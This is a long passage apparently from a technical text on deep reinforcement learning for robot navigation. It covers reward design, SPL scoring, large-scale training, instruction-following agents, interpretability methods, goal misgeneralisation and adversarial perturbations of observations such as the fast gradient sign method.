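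They also tried loop closure, a task borrowed from SLAM, in which the network predicts whether the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier. The full navigator in the table predicts only depth, from its second LSTM. Adding loop closure and a second depth prediction lowered the score slightly in every maze.

Depth prediction more than doubled the area under the learning curve in the large maze with a moving goal, from 37.0 to 82.1. Part of this gain may have come from removing a limit on rewards. Mirowski and colleagues limited the size of each reward for the simpler agents to keep training stable, but this made an apple worth as much as the goal. Agents that predicted depth stayed stable without the limit, so they could learn that the goal was worth ten times as much as an apple.

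Kulhánek and colleagues added more tasks of this kind. Their network also labelled the objects in the current view and in the target picture, which made it attend to the target early in training. In 16 simulated houses, the agent needed about 3 million frames to cut its average episode to 200 steps, compared with about 8 million without the extra visual tasks.

### Rewarding progress

Another way to give the agent more frequent rewards is to reward it for getting closer to the target. Tai and colleagues' laser robot received a bonus for arriving, a penalty for colliding, and otherwise a reward proportional to the reduction in its straight-line distance to the target. If the target is behind a wall, the robot therefore earns rewards for driving up to the wall and loses them again when it goes around.

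*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) instead used the length of the shortest walkable path, which the simulator can calculate from its map. The agent earned one point for each metre of progress and lost 0.01 points per step. At the end it earned up to 2.5 points, depending on how direct its route had been.

Suppose this agent is 10 metres from its goal and wanders a metre into a side corridor before turning back. It loses one point on the way in and regains it on the way out. With turns of 10 degrees and moves of 25 centimetres, the detour takes 44 extra steps, which lose it another 0.44 points. The final reward falls from 2.5 to 2.08 because the agent has travelled 12 metres instead of 10. In total, the agent loses only about 7 per cent of the roughly 12.1 points that a perfect straight run earns without a discount, but it learns of the mistake immediately.

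De Moraes and colleagues gave no reward for progress towards the target. Their robot earned 200 points for reaching it, lost 20 for a collision, and received nothing if it was still driving after 500 steps. Driving in circles therefore scored better than crashing, and the robot had to reach the target by chance before it could learn that anything scored better than circling. This reward scheme worked in small rooms, but learning would take far longer in a large building. Kulhánek and colleagues also rewarded only arrival, but in their multi-house experiment they started the agent near its target and gradually moved the starting point further away.

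### Success rate and SPL

Rewards differ too much between projects to compare agents. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues published recommendations from a working group on how to score navigation. The agent must have a "done" action and use it near the goal, because otherwise it might pass the goal by chance without recognising it. Nearness should follow the walkable path, so that the far side of a wall doesn't count as close. For the main score they proposed success weighted by path length (SPL):

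SPL = average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ) over all episodes

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the agent took. Four runs by the corridor robot might give these results:

| Shortest path | Path driven | Stopped at the dock? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12.5 m | Yes | 0.80 |
| 20 m | 20 m | Yes | 1.00 |
| 6 m | 24 m | Yes | 0.25 |
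| 15 m | 15 m | No | 0 |

The success rate is 75 per cent and the SPL is 2.05 / 4, or 0.51. Anderson and colleagues considered 0.5 a good score in a complex, unfamiliar building.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL doesn't penalise turning on the spot, and that it penalises the same detour more heavily on a short route than on a long one. A half-metre detour lowers the score to 0.80 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.98 on a 20-metre one, so scores from different sets of routes aren't comparable. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that takes a smooth curve around a corner may arrive sooner than one that stops and pivots, yet score lower. SPL also ignores collisions. It has nevertheless remained standard, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*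 (2026) calls it a key metric.

Success rates depend on how close to the goal the agent has to stop. Wijmans and colleagues required it to stop within 20 centimetres, while tests of instruction-following agents usually allow 3 metres.

### Training on 2.5 billion steps

Researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether learned navigation was any better than maps and planning. Wijmans and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons, in which classical methods beat learned ones trained for 5 million steps but lost to learned ones trained for 75 million, which were still improving. The team therefore trained an agent for 2.5 billion steps, which would take 80 years at one step per second.

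Decentralised distributed PPO (DD-PPO) ran on 64 graphics processors for under three days. Each processor simulated four agents, calculated its own gradient, and averaged it with the others', so no data was out of date. Large buildings take much longer to simulate than small ones, which would normally leave most processors waiting. Once about 60 per cent of the processors had finished collecting data, the program cut the rest short and trained on the data collected so far. With this rule, 256 processors handled 196 times as many steps per second as one.

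The agent had to reach a point in an unfamiliar building without a map, using a camera and a sensor that gave its position and heading relative to the start. A two-layer LSTM provided memory. Agents with different sensors did very differently on the validation buildings:

| Input | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, position and heading | 99.9% | 0.959 |
| Colour camera, position and heading | 99.1% | 0.929 |
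| Colour camera only | Not given | 0.15 |

With a depth camera, the agent failed about once in a thousand episodes, and its routes were nearly as short as those of a planner with a complete map. It reached about 90 per cent of its final performance within the first 100 million training steps. The camera mattered most on long routes. An agent without one managed short trips, mostly by turning to face the target and driving straight, but on trips of 20 to 25 metres its SPL was 0.3, against 0.95 with the depth camera.

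The last row shows how much the task depended on the position sensor. Classical systems get their position from SLAM, which is a large part of the work, but here the simulator supplied it. When the agent had its position, it did almost as well with an ordinary camera as with a depth camera. Without the position sensor, it rarely reached its goal efficiently, even after 2.5 billion training steps.

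### Agents that follow written instructions

Research on learned navigation has since moved towards agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, such as leaving a bedroom and stopping beside the stairs. The standard test, Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments (R2R-CE), uses scanned buildings that the agents have not trained in. The agent moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time and must stop within 3 metres of the goal. In 2024, an agent called NaVid succeeded in 37.4 per cent of episodes. *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) reached 76.7 per cent, and 80.1 per cent on a related test with longer instructions.

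These agents start from language models that can also process images, so they already recognise stairs and bedrooms. Most then learn by imitation, which means they are trained to predict the action an expert took. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover from one. DAgger addresses this by letting the agent navigate, recording where it ends up, and training it on the correct action from there. Reinforcement learning may follow.

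| Agent | Training | Success on R2R-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Imitation, DAgger, reinforcement learning | 76.7% |
| Efficient-VLN | Imitation, DAgger | 73.2% |
| *Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) | Imitation, DAgger, reinforcement learning | 69.9% |
| *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) | Imitation, reinforcement learning | 66.2% |
| Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNav* | Imitation, DAgger | 53.3% |

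Most of the score comes from imitation, and reinforcement learning raises it further. With a model of 4 billion weights, Hong and colleagues reached 57.9 per cent from demonstrations alone. DAgger raised this to 65.4 and reinforcement learning to 73.8. Across four models, reinforcement learning added between 7.5 and 10.2 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from extra variety, because the reinforcement learning stage also used newly generated routes and instructions. *Embodied-Navigator* reports a similar gain, from 55.7 to 66.2 per cent. But reinforcement learning isn't essential for a high score, since Efficient-VLN came second without it.

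The reinforcement learning here resembles PPO more than DQN. Hong and colleagues used a relative of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each instruction and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Replacing this reward with each attempt's SPL slightly lowered the success rate and even the SPL itself. The sparse 0-or-1 reward was enough because the agent already succeeded more than half the time after imitation learning.

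Reinforcement learning may also help an agent recover from a mistake. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) forced two agents to take the move they rated worst at each of the first three steps. The agent trained with reinforcement learning then had an SPL of 62.7 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained by imitation. Their success rates were almost the same, at 75.4 and 74.2 per cent, so the main benefit was a shorter way back. This test used an easier version of the task, in which agents jump between fixed viewpoints.

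Frame stacking has returned in these agents in a different form. Hong and colleagues give the model its current image and eight others spread evenly across everything it has seen so far. Unlike the last four images, these can include a sign from the start of the route. In a test with demonstrations from one dataset, this method had a success rate of 53.6 per cent, compared with 51.9 for keeping every image and 35.7 for storing the whole history, including past actions, as a running conversation. More memory can therefore make an agent perform worse if it can't pick out the relevant parts.

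The smallest agent in the table has 2 billion weights and trained in about 31 hours on one consumer graphics card. Karim and colleagues had it predict the direction of the route relative to its own heading, instead of marking a point in the camera image. In more than half of the test episodes, the route starts behind the agent, so the image contains no point to mark. With the same weights, steering by direction raised success from 39.7 to 53.6 per cent. In many of the remaining failures, the agent did not stop in the right place. With a perfect judge deciding when to stop, the same agent succeeded in 72.5 per cent of episodes.

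## Finding out what the policy relies on

A navigation agent with a high success rate may still rely on the wrong information. The corridor robot could reach its dock by recognising it, by following the left-hand wall, or by repeating a memorised series of moves. If the dock and the starting point stay where they were in training, all three strategies may have the same success rate.

Success rates can also hide collisions, because many simulators let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) made obstacles stop the agent instead. In that setting, a simple collision guard raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, which shows how often they had been hitting obstacles.

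### Why several cues can fit the same training data

Training adjusts the weights to raise the return, and any feature that predicts return in the training data will serve. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) divides an observation into a feature u that should determine the action, such as an object's shape and position, and a shortcut v, such as a background that always appears with it. An ideal policy satisfies

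P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

so that v makes no difference once u is known. If u and v always occur together in training, nothing in the data penalises a policy for using v. The network may even prefer v when u predicts the right action better, because v is easier to learn.

A two-weight network illustrates this. Suppose it must predict x, the corridor robot's progress towards the dock, from the dock's apparent size and the position of the ceiling lamps. In the training corridor, the first input equals x and the second equals 3x, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 give perfect predictions. Gradient descent from zero ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, so 90 per cent of the prediction comes from the lamps because that input varies more. The training error is zero, but the prediction fails in a building with different lamps.

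In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for a one-step control problem with a linear policy. Gradient descent could not remove the part of the policy that depended on irrelevant inputs. In experiments on problems with more than one step, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

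Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues the wrong goal.

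Training on 100,000 levels didn't help because the coin was at the end of every level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, although they shared their image-processing layers. In 950 images, the critic's value was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran straight through on all 114 occasions, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall. A builder therefore can't use the critic's predictions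 to find out what the policy is pursuing.

A single object can also provide ambiguous cues. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The goal's colour and shape had always appeared together in training, so the agent was rewarded equally for following either one.

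### Holding out maps, goals and starts

The most direct test is to change whatever the agent could have memorised. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) did this with a simplified version of Mirowski and colleagues' A3C maze navigator, generating 1,100 random mazes and keeping 100 of them out of training. As in the original experiments, the agent had to find a goal and then keep returning to it after each restart, here for 1,200 steps.

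Dhiman and colleagues used two measures. One divides the time the agent takes to first find the goal by the average time it takes on later trips. If it needs 300 steps at first and 100 on each later trip, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that finding the goal once didn't help. The other divides the distance the agent travels on later trips by the shortest possible distance, so the best possible value is 1.

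| Start | Goal | Maze | Faster after the first find? | Later routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | One | No, goal already known | Near shortest |
| Random | Fixed | One | No, goal already known | Near shortest |
| Fixed | Random | One | Yes | Longer than necessary |
| Random | Random | One | Yes | Longer than necessary |
| Random | Random | 1,000 | No | Much longer than necessary |

When trained in one maze with a moving goal, the agent remembered where it had found the goal and used this to return, though not by the shortest route. When trained on 1,000 mazes, it could not do this. The tests in the last row used ten mazes from the training set, so unfamiliar surroundings can't be the whole explanation. An agent trained in one maze can store the layout in its weights, but with a thousand mazes it has to work out the layout during the episode, which this agent apparently never learned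 to do.

In the 100 unseen mazes, neither measure showed any use of a map either. Average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed flat up to 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a general way of exploring and that 100 mazes were enough to learn it. Changing the wall textures or removing the apples that served as small extra rewards made no significant difference, so differences in how the mazes looked did not cause the agent's failure.

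They also tested the agent in two simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route 50.4 per cent of the time in a square loop, where it tended to set off in whichever direction it was facing, and 42.6 per cent of the time in the other maze. Neither result is better than chance, although the second varied so much (±35.1 points) that it means little on its own.

This was one network design from 2018. The DD-PPO agent of 2019 reached nearly every goal in unfamiliar buildings, but it received the goal's coordinates and had to reach each goal only once, so its score doesn't show whether it could have remembered the way back.

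Builders can also leave part of a building out of training and test the agent there. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, did this with 3D scans of a castle and an office. In the simulated office, an agent trained only there succeeded in all five test episodes in familiar areas but only two of five in unfamiliar ones. An agent that had first trained in 72 other buildings succeeded in all ten. On a real robot, however, the office-only agent succeeded in four of five episodes in each kind of area, and five episodes are too few to tell whether the gap in simulation came from memorisation or chance.

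### Removing or freezing an input

A builder can black out the camera, or freeze it by repeating one old image, while the other sensors work normally. If the success rate barely falls, the policy didn't need the camera. A large fall is harder to interpret, because the network has never received a black image and may respond to it unpredictably. Retraining without the camera avoids this problem, but it only shows whether the task is possible without the camera, not whether the original policy used it.

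Song and colleagues retrained agents on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving right. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer reached the same training score, 5,000, as one that saw the full image. The scoreboard changes as the agent advances, so in a familiar level the agent can use it to choose its next action. Blacking out the scoreboard during training instead raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gain is probably real, but the scoreboard explains only a small part of the drop from 5,000 on unseen levels.

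In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied an agent without vision that received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It still reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in unfamiliar simulated houses. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded in 94.0 per cent. The camera's benefit was more efficient routes, with SPL (success weighted by path length) of 83.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent without it. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that an agent uses its camera.

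The blind agent relied on the history of its own movement. If it tried to drive forward and its position hardly changed, it had hit something. It spent most of each episode close to a wall. When Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the current observation, it almost never succeeded. Performance improved as the memory got longer, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average. The simulator reported every movement exactly, but a real robot's position estimate drifts, so this strategy would be less reliable on hardware.

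Training conditions determined whether the strategy appeared. Another blind agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates, where it could memorise the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### Swapping in inputs from another episode

Replacing an input with a recording from another episode keeps it realistic. Suppose the target-driven robot of Zhu and colleagues is heading for a door, and the builder replaces its target picture with one of a microwave. If the robot still drives to the door, it isn't using the picture. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes a similar weakness in vision-language-action models, where instructions have little effect on the robot's actions when the scene's appearance already determines them.

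Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent reach its goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent at the original starting point. The second agent had an SPL of 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the first, because it left out detours and took shortcuts. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start, so the memory held more than a list of moves. With an empty memory, the second agent scored about 13 points lower, so the copied memory accounts for most, but not all, of the 22-point gain.

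Researchers can also swap activity inside the network. Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, studied three vision-language-action models that steer a robot after a moving person. A simulated bump turns the robot until the person is out of view. They rendered each bump a second time in the opposite direction, with all earlier images identical, and copied parts of the network's activity from the mirrored run into the original. The share of the mirrored bump's effect that a copied part carries is

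M = Σ sign(Dₑ)Δₑ / Σ |Dₑ|

where Dₑ is how much mirroring bump e changes the robot's turn, and Δₑ is how much copying the part changes it. If mirroring changes the turn by 20 degrees and copying changes it by 1 degree in the same direction, M is 5 per cent.

Zlotnikov and colleagues could read the direction of a large bump from the model's activity just before it chose its action, but the component that carried this direction accounted for only a few per cent of the effect on the turn. A scripted controller that knew the true direction found the person again significantly more often than one that guessed, so the information would have been useful.

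### Reading the hidden layers with a probe

Zlotnikov and colleagues used a probe to read the bump's direction. A probe is a simple classifier, like the one Mirowski and colleagues used to locate their maze agent from its internal activity. Probes are usually linear, so they can detect only information that the network already represents in a simple form.

Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents that had no collision sensor, yet a linear probe of the agents' memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 per cent accuracy. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96 per cent. A more complex decoder produced a floor plan from the memory. Its overlap with the true plan (the area they share divided by the area they jointly cover) averaged 32.5 per cent. Houses have predictable layouts, so a decoder can get part of a plan right from typical layouts alone. But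 the overlap was 12.5 per cent when the decoder used the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path, so the difference must come from what the agent had learned to store.

The same method gave no conclusive evidence of a map in agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a camera allows easier solutions, so the agent doesn't have to build a map during training.

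An agent can navigate better than another even when its position is harder to decode from its internal activity. In the I-shaped maze of Mirowski and colleagues, a probe located the plain LSTM agent correctly 87.8 per cent of the time, and that agent scored 203. The best full navigator scored 269, although the probe located it correctly only 62.3 per cent of the time. Diagonally opposite arms of that maze require the same turns, so a policy can navigate well without distinguishing between them.

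More recent work has decoded plans as well as positions from agents' memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decoded an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future from its current memory. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studied 262 runs by a fast-moving real robot and found parts of the scene's layout in its memory, along with fairly precise short-range plans. In a simulated drone, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) found that memory retained information absent from the current observation. The next action was the easiest to decode, which is unsurprising because the policy picks its action from the same activity. Future positions may also be decodable just because an agent moves in regular ways.

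To show that a policy uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, disturbed the most informative parts of a maze agent's activity, and its navigation got sharply worse. But disturbing a network can worsen its performance for many reasons, so a specific change in behaviour is better evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a change in an agent that pushes boxes to targets. Editing the agent's internal activity to favour an unnecessarily long route caused it to plan and follow that route.

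### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output. One method calculates the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Another blurs a small patch and measures how much the output changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes researchers using blurring to draw separate maps for an A3C agent's policy and its value estimate. The maps are easy to make and look convincing. Dhiman and colleagues found that their maze agent's map usually shrank to a thin band across the middle of the image. They guessed that this band contained all the information the agent needed, but didn't test this.

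Guesses about what a policy relies on often go untested. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to interpret agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on A2C agents. They changed the game itself instead of the pixels, so every image was still one the game could produce.

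- In Breakout, the map lit up around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim the ball at gaps. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened on one side and strengthened on the other. It depended on the location, so the agent had not learned a general rule about gaps.
- In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Freezing, resetting, randomising or counting down the score lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because it died earlier. The saliency of the score hardly changed. The map had correctly identified an input that mattered but gave no indication of how the agent used it.
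- Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, as if the agent were watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas but cannot establish explanations. Song and colleagues used the maps to explore. Their maps highlighted Sonic's scoreboard, and the retraining experiments then confirmed that an agent could rely on it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to make the maps more systematic by measuring how an agent's attention changes during training. This makes agents easier to compare, but experiments are still needed to show how a change in attention affects behaviour.

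Sadek and colleagues ran a simple version of such an experiment on a real robot. When they placed boxes between the robot and its goal, the map highlighted the boxes. The depth image had the most influence when the boxes blocked the robot completely and it turned away. They then moved the boxes out of the way but kept them in view, and the map no longer highlighted mainly the boxes.

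## Why a small change in the input can change the action

A robot can change its action even when the room stays the same and only the image changes, because of sensor noise or because somebody has tampered with the data before it reaches the network. Any such change to an observation before it reaches the policy is a perturbation. An adversary is a person or program that chooses perturbations to make the policy perform badly. Some harmful perturbations are far too small for a person to see.

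### The policy acts on what it receives

A policy chooses actions based only on its observations, so it responds to a false observation as it would to a true one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite position. If the position is wrong, the car can hit a wall by following a route that would be safe from the reported position.

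In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked a DQN agent playing Pong in a similar way. They calculated which few pixels to change for the greatest effect, and the changes created a false ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point. When they instead spread tiny, invisible changes over the whole image, the agent missed again, which is harder to explain than the miss caused by the false ball.

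Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect of a perturbation with a short formula. If the policy π receives h(s) when the true state is s, the robot behaves as though it had the policy

π_h(a | s) = π(a | h(s))

A robot with perturbed observations acts as if it had accurate observations but followed a different policy. The usual definitions of return and value apply to that different policy, which may be much worse than the original.

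### The action gap

DQN picks the action with the highest value, so a perturbation changes the robot's choice only if it changes which action has the highest value. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. When the corridor robot is three steps from the dock, its values are 9.78 for going forward and 9.57 for turning left, a gap of 0.21. If a perturbation lowers the first value by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11, the robot turns left.

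Robots tend to have small action gaps because they make decisions often. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, argue that the size of the gap may be crucial for systems that act at short intervals, where small errors in the values can change the action. Suppose the corridor robot chose ten times as often, driving 5 centimetres or turning 9 degrees each time, with the discount and step cost scaled to match. A wrong choice would waste much less time, so the gap would shrink from 0.21 to about 0.02.

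An A3C policy draws its action from probabilities, so the same perturbation has a more gradual effect. If the policy goes forward 60 per cent of the time and turns left 40 per cent, reducing the difference between the two underlying scores by 0.28 changes the probabilities to 53 and 47 per cent. In DQN, a shift of that size either leaves the action unchanged or switches it to another. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues found DQN agents more sensitive than A3C agents, although they did not test this explanation.

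### Many tiny changes that add up

The simplest case is a policy whose score for each action is a weighted sum of its inputs. The gap between two actions is then also a weighted sum:

gap = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₙxₙ + constant

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, such as the brightness of one pixel, and dᵢ is the difference between the two actions' weights for that input. The adversary may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. (This ε has nothing to do with the exploration rate in DQN or the clipping range in PPO.) To reduce the gap as much as possible, the adversary lowers every input with a positive dᵢ by ε and raises every input with a negative dᵢ by ε. Each change then reduces the gap by ε|dᵢ|, and the total reduction is

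ε(|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of the weight differences. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for image classifiers. The largest change to any single pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the combined effect grows in proportion to their number.

Random noise is much less effective because most of its changes cancel out. If every input goes up or down by ε at random, and the weight differences are all about the same size, the gap typically shifts by only εm√n, which is √n times smaller than the shift from a deliberately chosen change. The table uses ε = 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and an assumed average weight difference of 0.01. It uses the same values for the laser distances so that only the number of inputs varies.

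| Input | Number of values | Aligned changes | Random changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stacked 84 × 84 frames | 28,224 | 0.28 | 0.0017 | 168 |
| Newest frame only | 7,056 | 0.07 | 0.0008 | 84 |
| Ten laser distances | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 3 |

A shift of 0.28 is enough to reverse the corridor robot's gap of 0.21. Random noise of the same size as the input change shifts the gap by less than a hundredth of what is needed, so a robot can work well in ordinary noise even though a small deliberate change can easily alter its action. In Seaquest, where Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.04, the same input change would be enough if the weights differed by an average of only 0.0014.

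The 0.01 is an assumption, and the ratio would be about 134 instead of 168 if the weight differences followed a bell curve. Neither detail changes the conclusion that more inputs give an adversary a much greater advantage over chance.

Huang and colleagues found that a budget of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, so saving the perturbed image in that format would remove the perturbation. An adversary using changes this small must therefore alter the numbers after the camera has produced them. With a budget of one full brightness level, which survives in an 8-bit image, the shift in the example would be about 1.1.

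### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but for a small enough change it behaves almost like one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build the fast gradient sign method, which finds a harmful perturbation in four steps:

1. The program runs the network on the true observation o and notes the action a\* with the highest probability.
2. It defines a cost J = −log π(a\* | o), which rises as that action becomes less likely.
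3. It calculates the gradient of J with respect to every input. This is the same calculus that trains the network, except that it gives the effect of changing each pixel instead of each weight.
4. It changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the cost.

For a small perturbation η, the cost is approximately

J(o + η) ≈ J(o) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for input i. This is a weighted sum again, so the best choice within the budget is

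η = ε sign(∇ₒJ)

The method needs only one gradient calculation per observation, which makes it fast enough to use at every step of an episode.

DQN needs one adjustment. It gives its best action a probability of 1 and all others 0, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters those numbers. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to change the pixels. Huang and colleagues first turn the action values into smoother probabilities with a softmax:

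p(a) = exp Q(o, a) / Σ exp Q(o, b), summed over all actions b

Three steps from the dock, this gives a probability of 29 per cent to going forward and 24 per cent to each of the other three actions. These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so the program can calculate a useful gradient. The agent still takes the action with the highest value.

With a softmax, the gradient of the cost works out as

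∇J = Σ p(a) [∇Q(o, a) − ∇Q(o, a\*)]

Each bracketed term is the rate at which one alternative's score rises relative to that of the chosen action. With two actions, the method directly reduces the gap between their scores. With more, it tries to raise all the alternatives at once, weighted by their probabilities, so it may miss a perturbation that would have raised just one of them above a\*.

The false ball in Pong came from a variant of the attack that limits the total change to εn, where n is the number of inputs, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. With 28,224 inputs and ε at 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. The adversary applies this change to the inputs with the steepest gradients.

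### What the linear approximation hides

Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of its input space, but its slope changes at every boundary between regions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they are too linear, and took the success of their method for finding such changes as evidence. Huang and colleagues similarly said the method works because the linear regions are often surprisingly large.

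Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this assumption on image classifiers. They calculated every boundary between linear regions on the straight line from an image to its perturbed version. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation would place both images in the same region. On average, the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250 per cent. Networks trained to resist perturbations were closer to linear than ordinary ones, contrary to the "too linear" explanation.

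The fast gradient sign method can therefore work even where the linear approximation is poor. The shift of 0.28 is a first estimate, and the true shift could be larger or smaller. Smaller perturbations should cross fewer boundaries, so the estimate is more reliable at a budget of 0.001 than at a large one. An adversary can also take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested DQN agents.

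Policies with few inputs can also be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues tested a PPO policy that receives only 17 numbers and controls a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2d. Aligned changes to 17 inputs should shift a linear score only about four times as far as random ones. Yet random noise lowered the robot's average score by 3 per cent, while the strongest perturbations of the same size lowered it by 80 per cent. The limit on changes, 0.05 for each normalised input, was larger than in the image example, but it applied equally to the random noise.

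### What acting in a loop adds

A robot that takes a wrong turn changes what it will observe next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next photograph. If the turn leads somewhere the robot rarely went in training, the policy's estimates there are less reliable, and further mistakes become more likely.

The damage this does depends on how quickly the robot recovers. Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent probability of leaving its familiar route at each step and, once off it, a probability r of returning at each step. In the long run it spends 0.01/(0.01 + r) of its time off the route, which is 2 per cent if r is 50 per cent, but 17 per cent if r is 5 per cent. If a wrong turn takes it through a fire door that locks behind it, r is zero and the robot never returns to the route.

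The action gap understates how much repeated mistakes reduce the return. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the optimal value of an inferior action is calculated as if the agent takes it once and then acts optimally. One left turn lowers the corridor robot's return by only 0.21 points. If an adversary makes it turn left at every step, it spins on the spot and never reaches the dock, and its return falls from 9.78 to −1.

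Memory can prolong the effect of a single bad observation. With four stacked frames, a corrupted frame stays in the input for four decisions. An adversary who can alter only the newest frame can change fewer pixels at first, but each altered frame also influences the next three decisions. A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how long an observation can influence its decisions. The blind navigation agents that Wijmans and colleagues studied benefited from memories of up to about 1,000 steps, so a false position reading could in principle mislead such an agent for just as long.

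The loop can also help the robot. A DQN or A3C agent chooses each action from its latest observations, so if the robot is facing a wall when the next clean image arrives, the agent can turn it back. A brief disturbance may then set the robot back only a couple of steps, whereas a program that played back a fixed list of moves would never recover.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures which of these tendencies wins with a Lyapunov exponent, λ. After a small disturbance, the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs changes roughly as

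difference after t steps ≈ initial difference × exp(λt)

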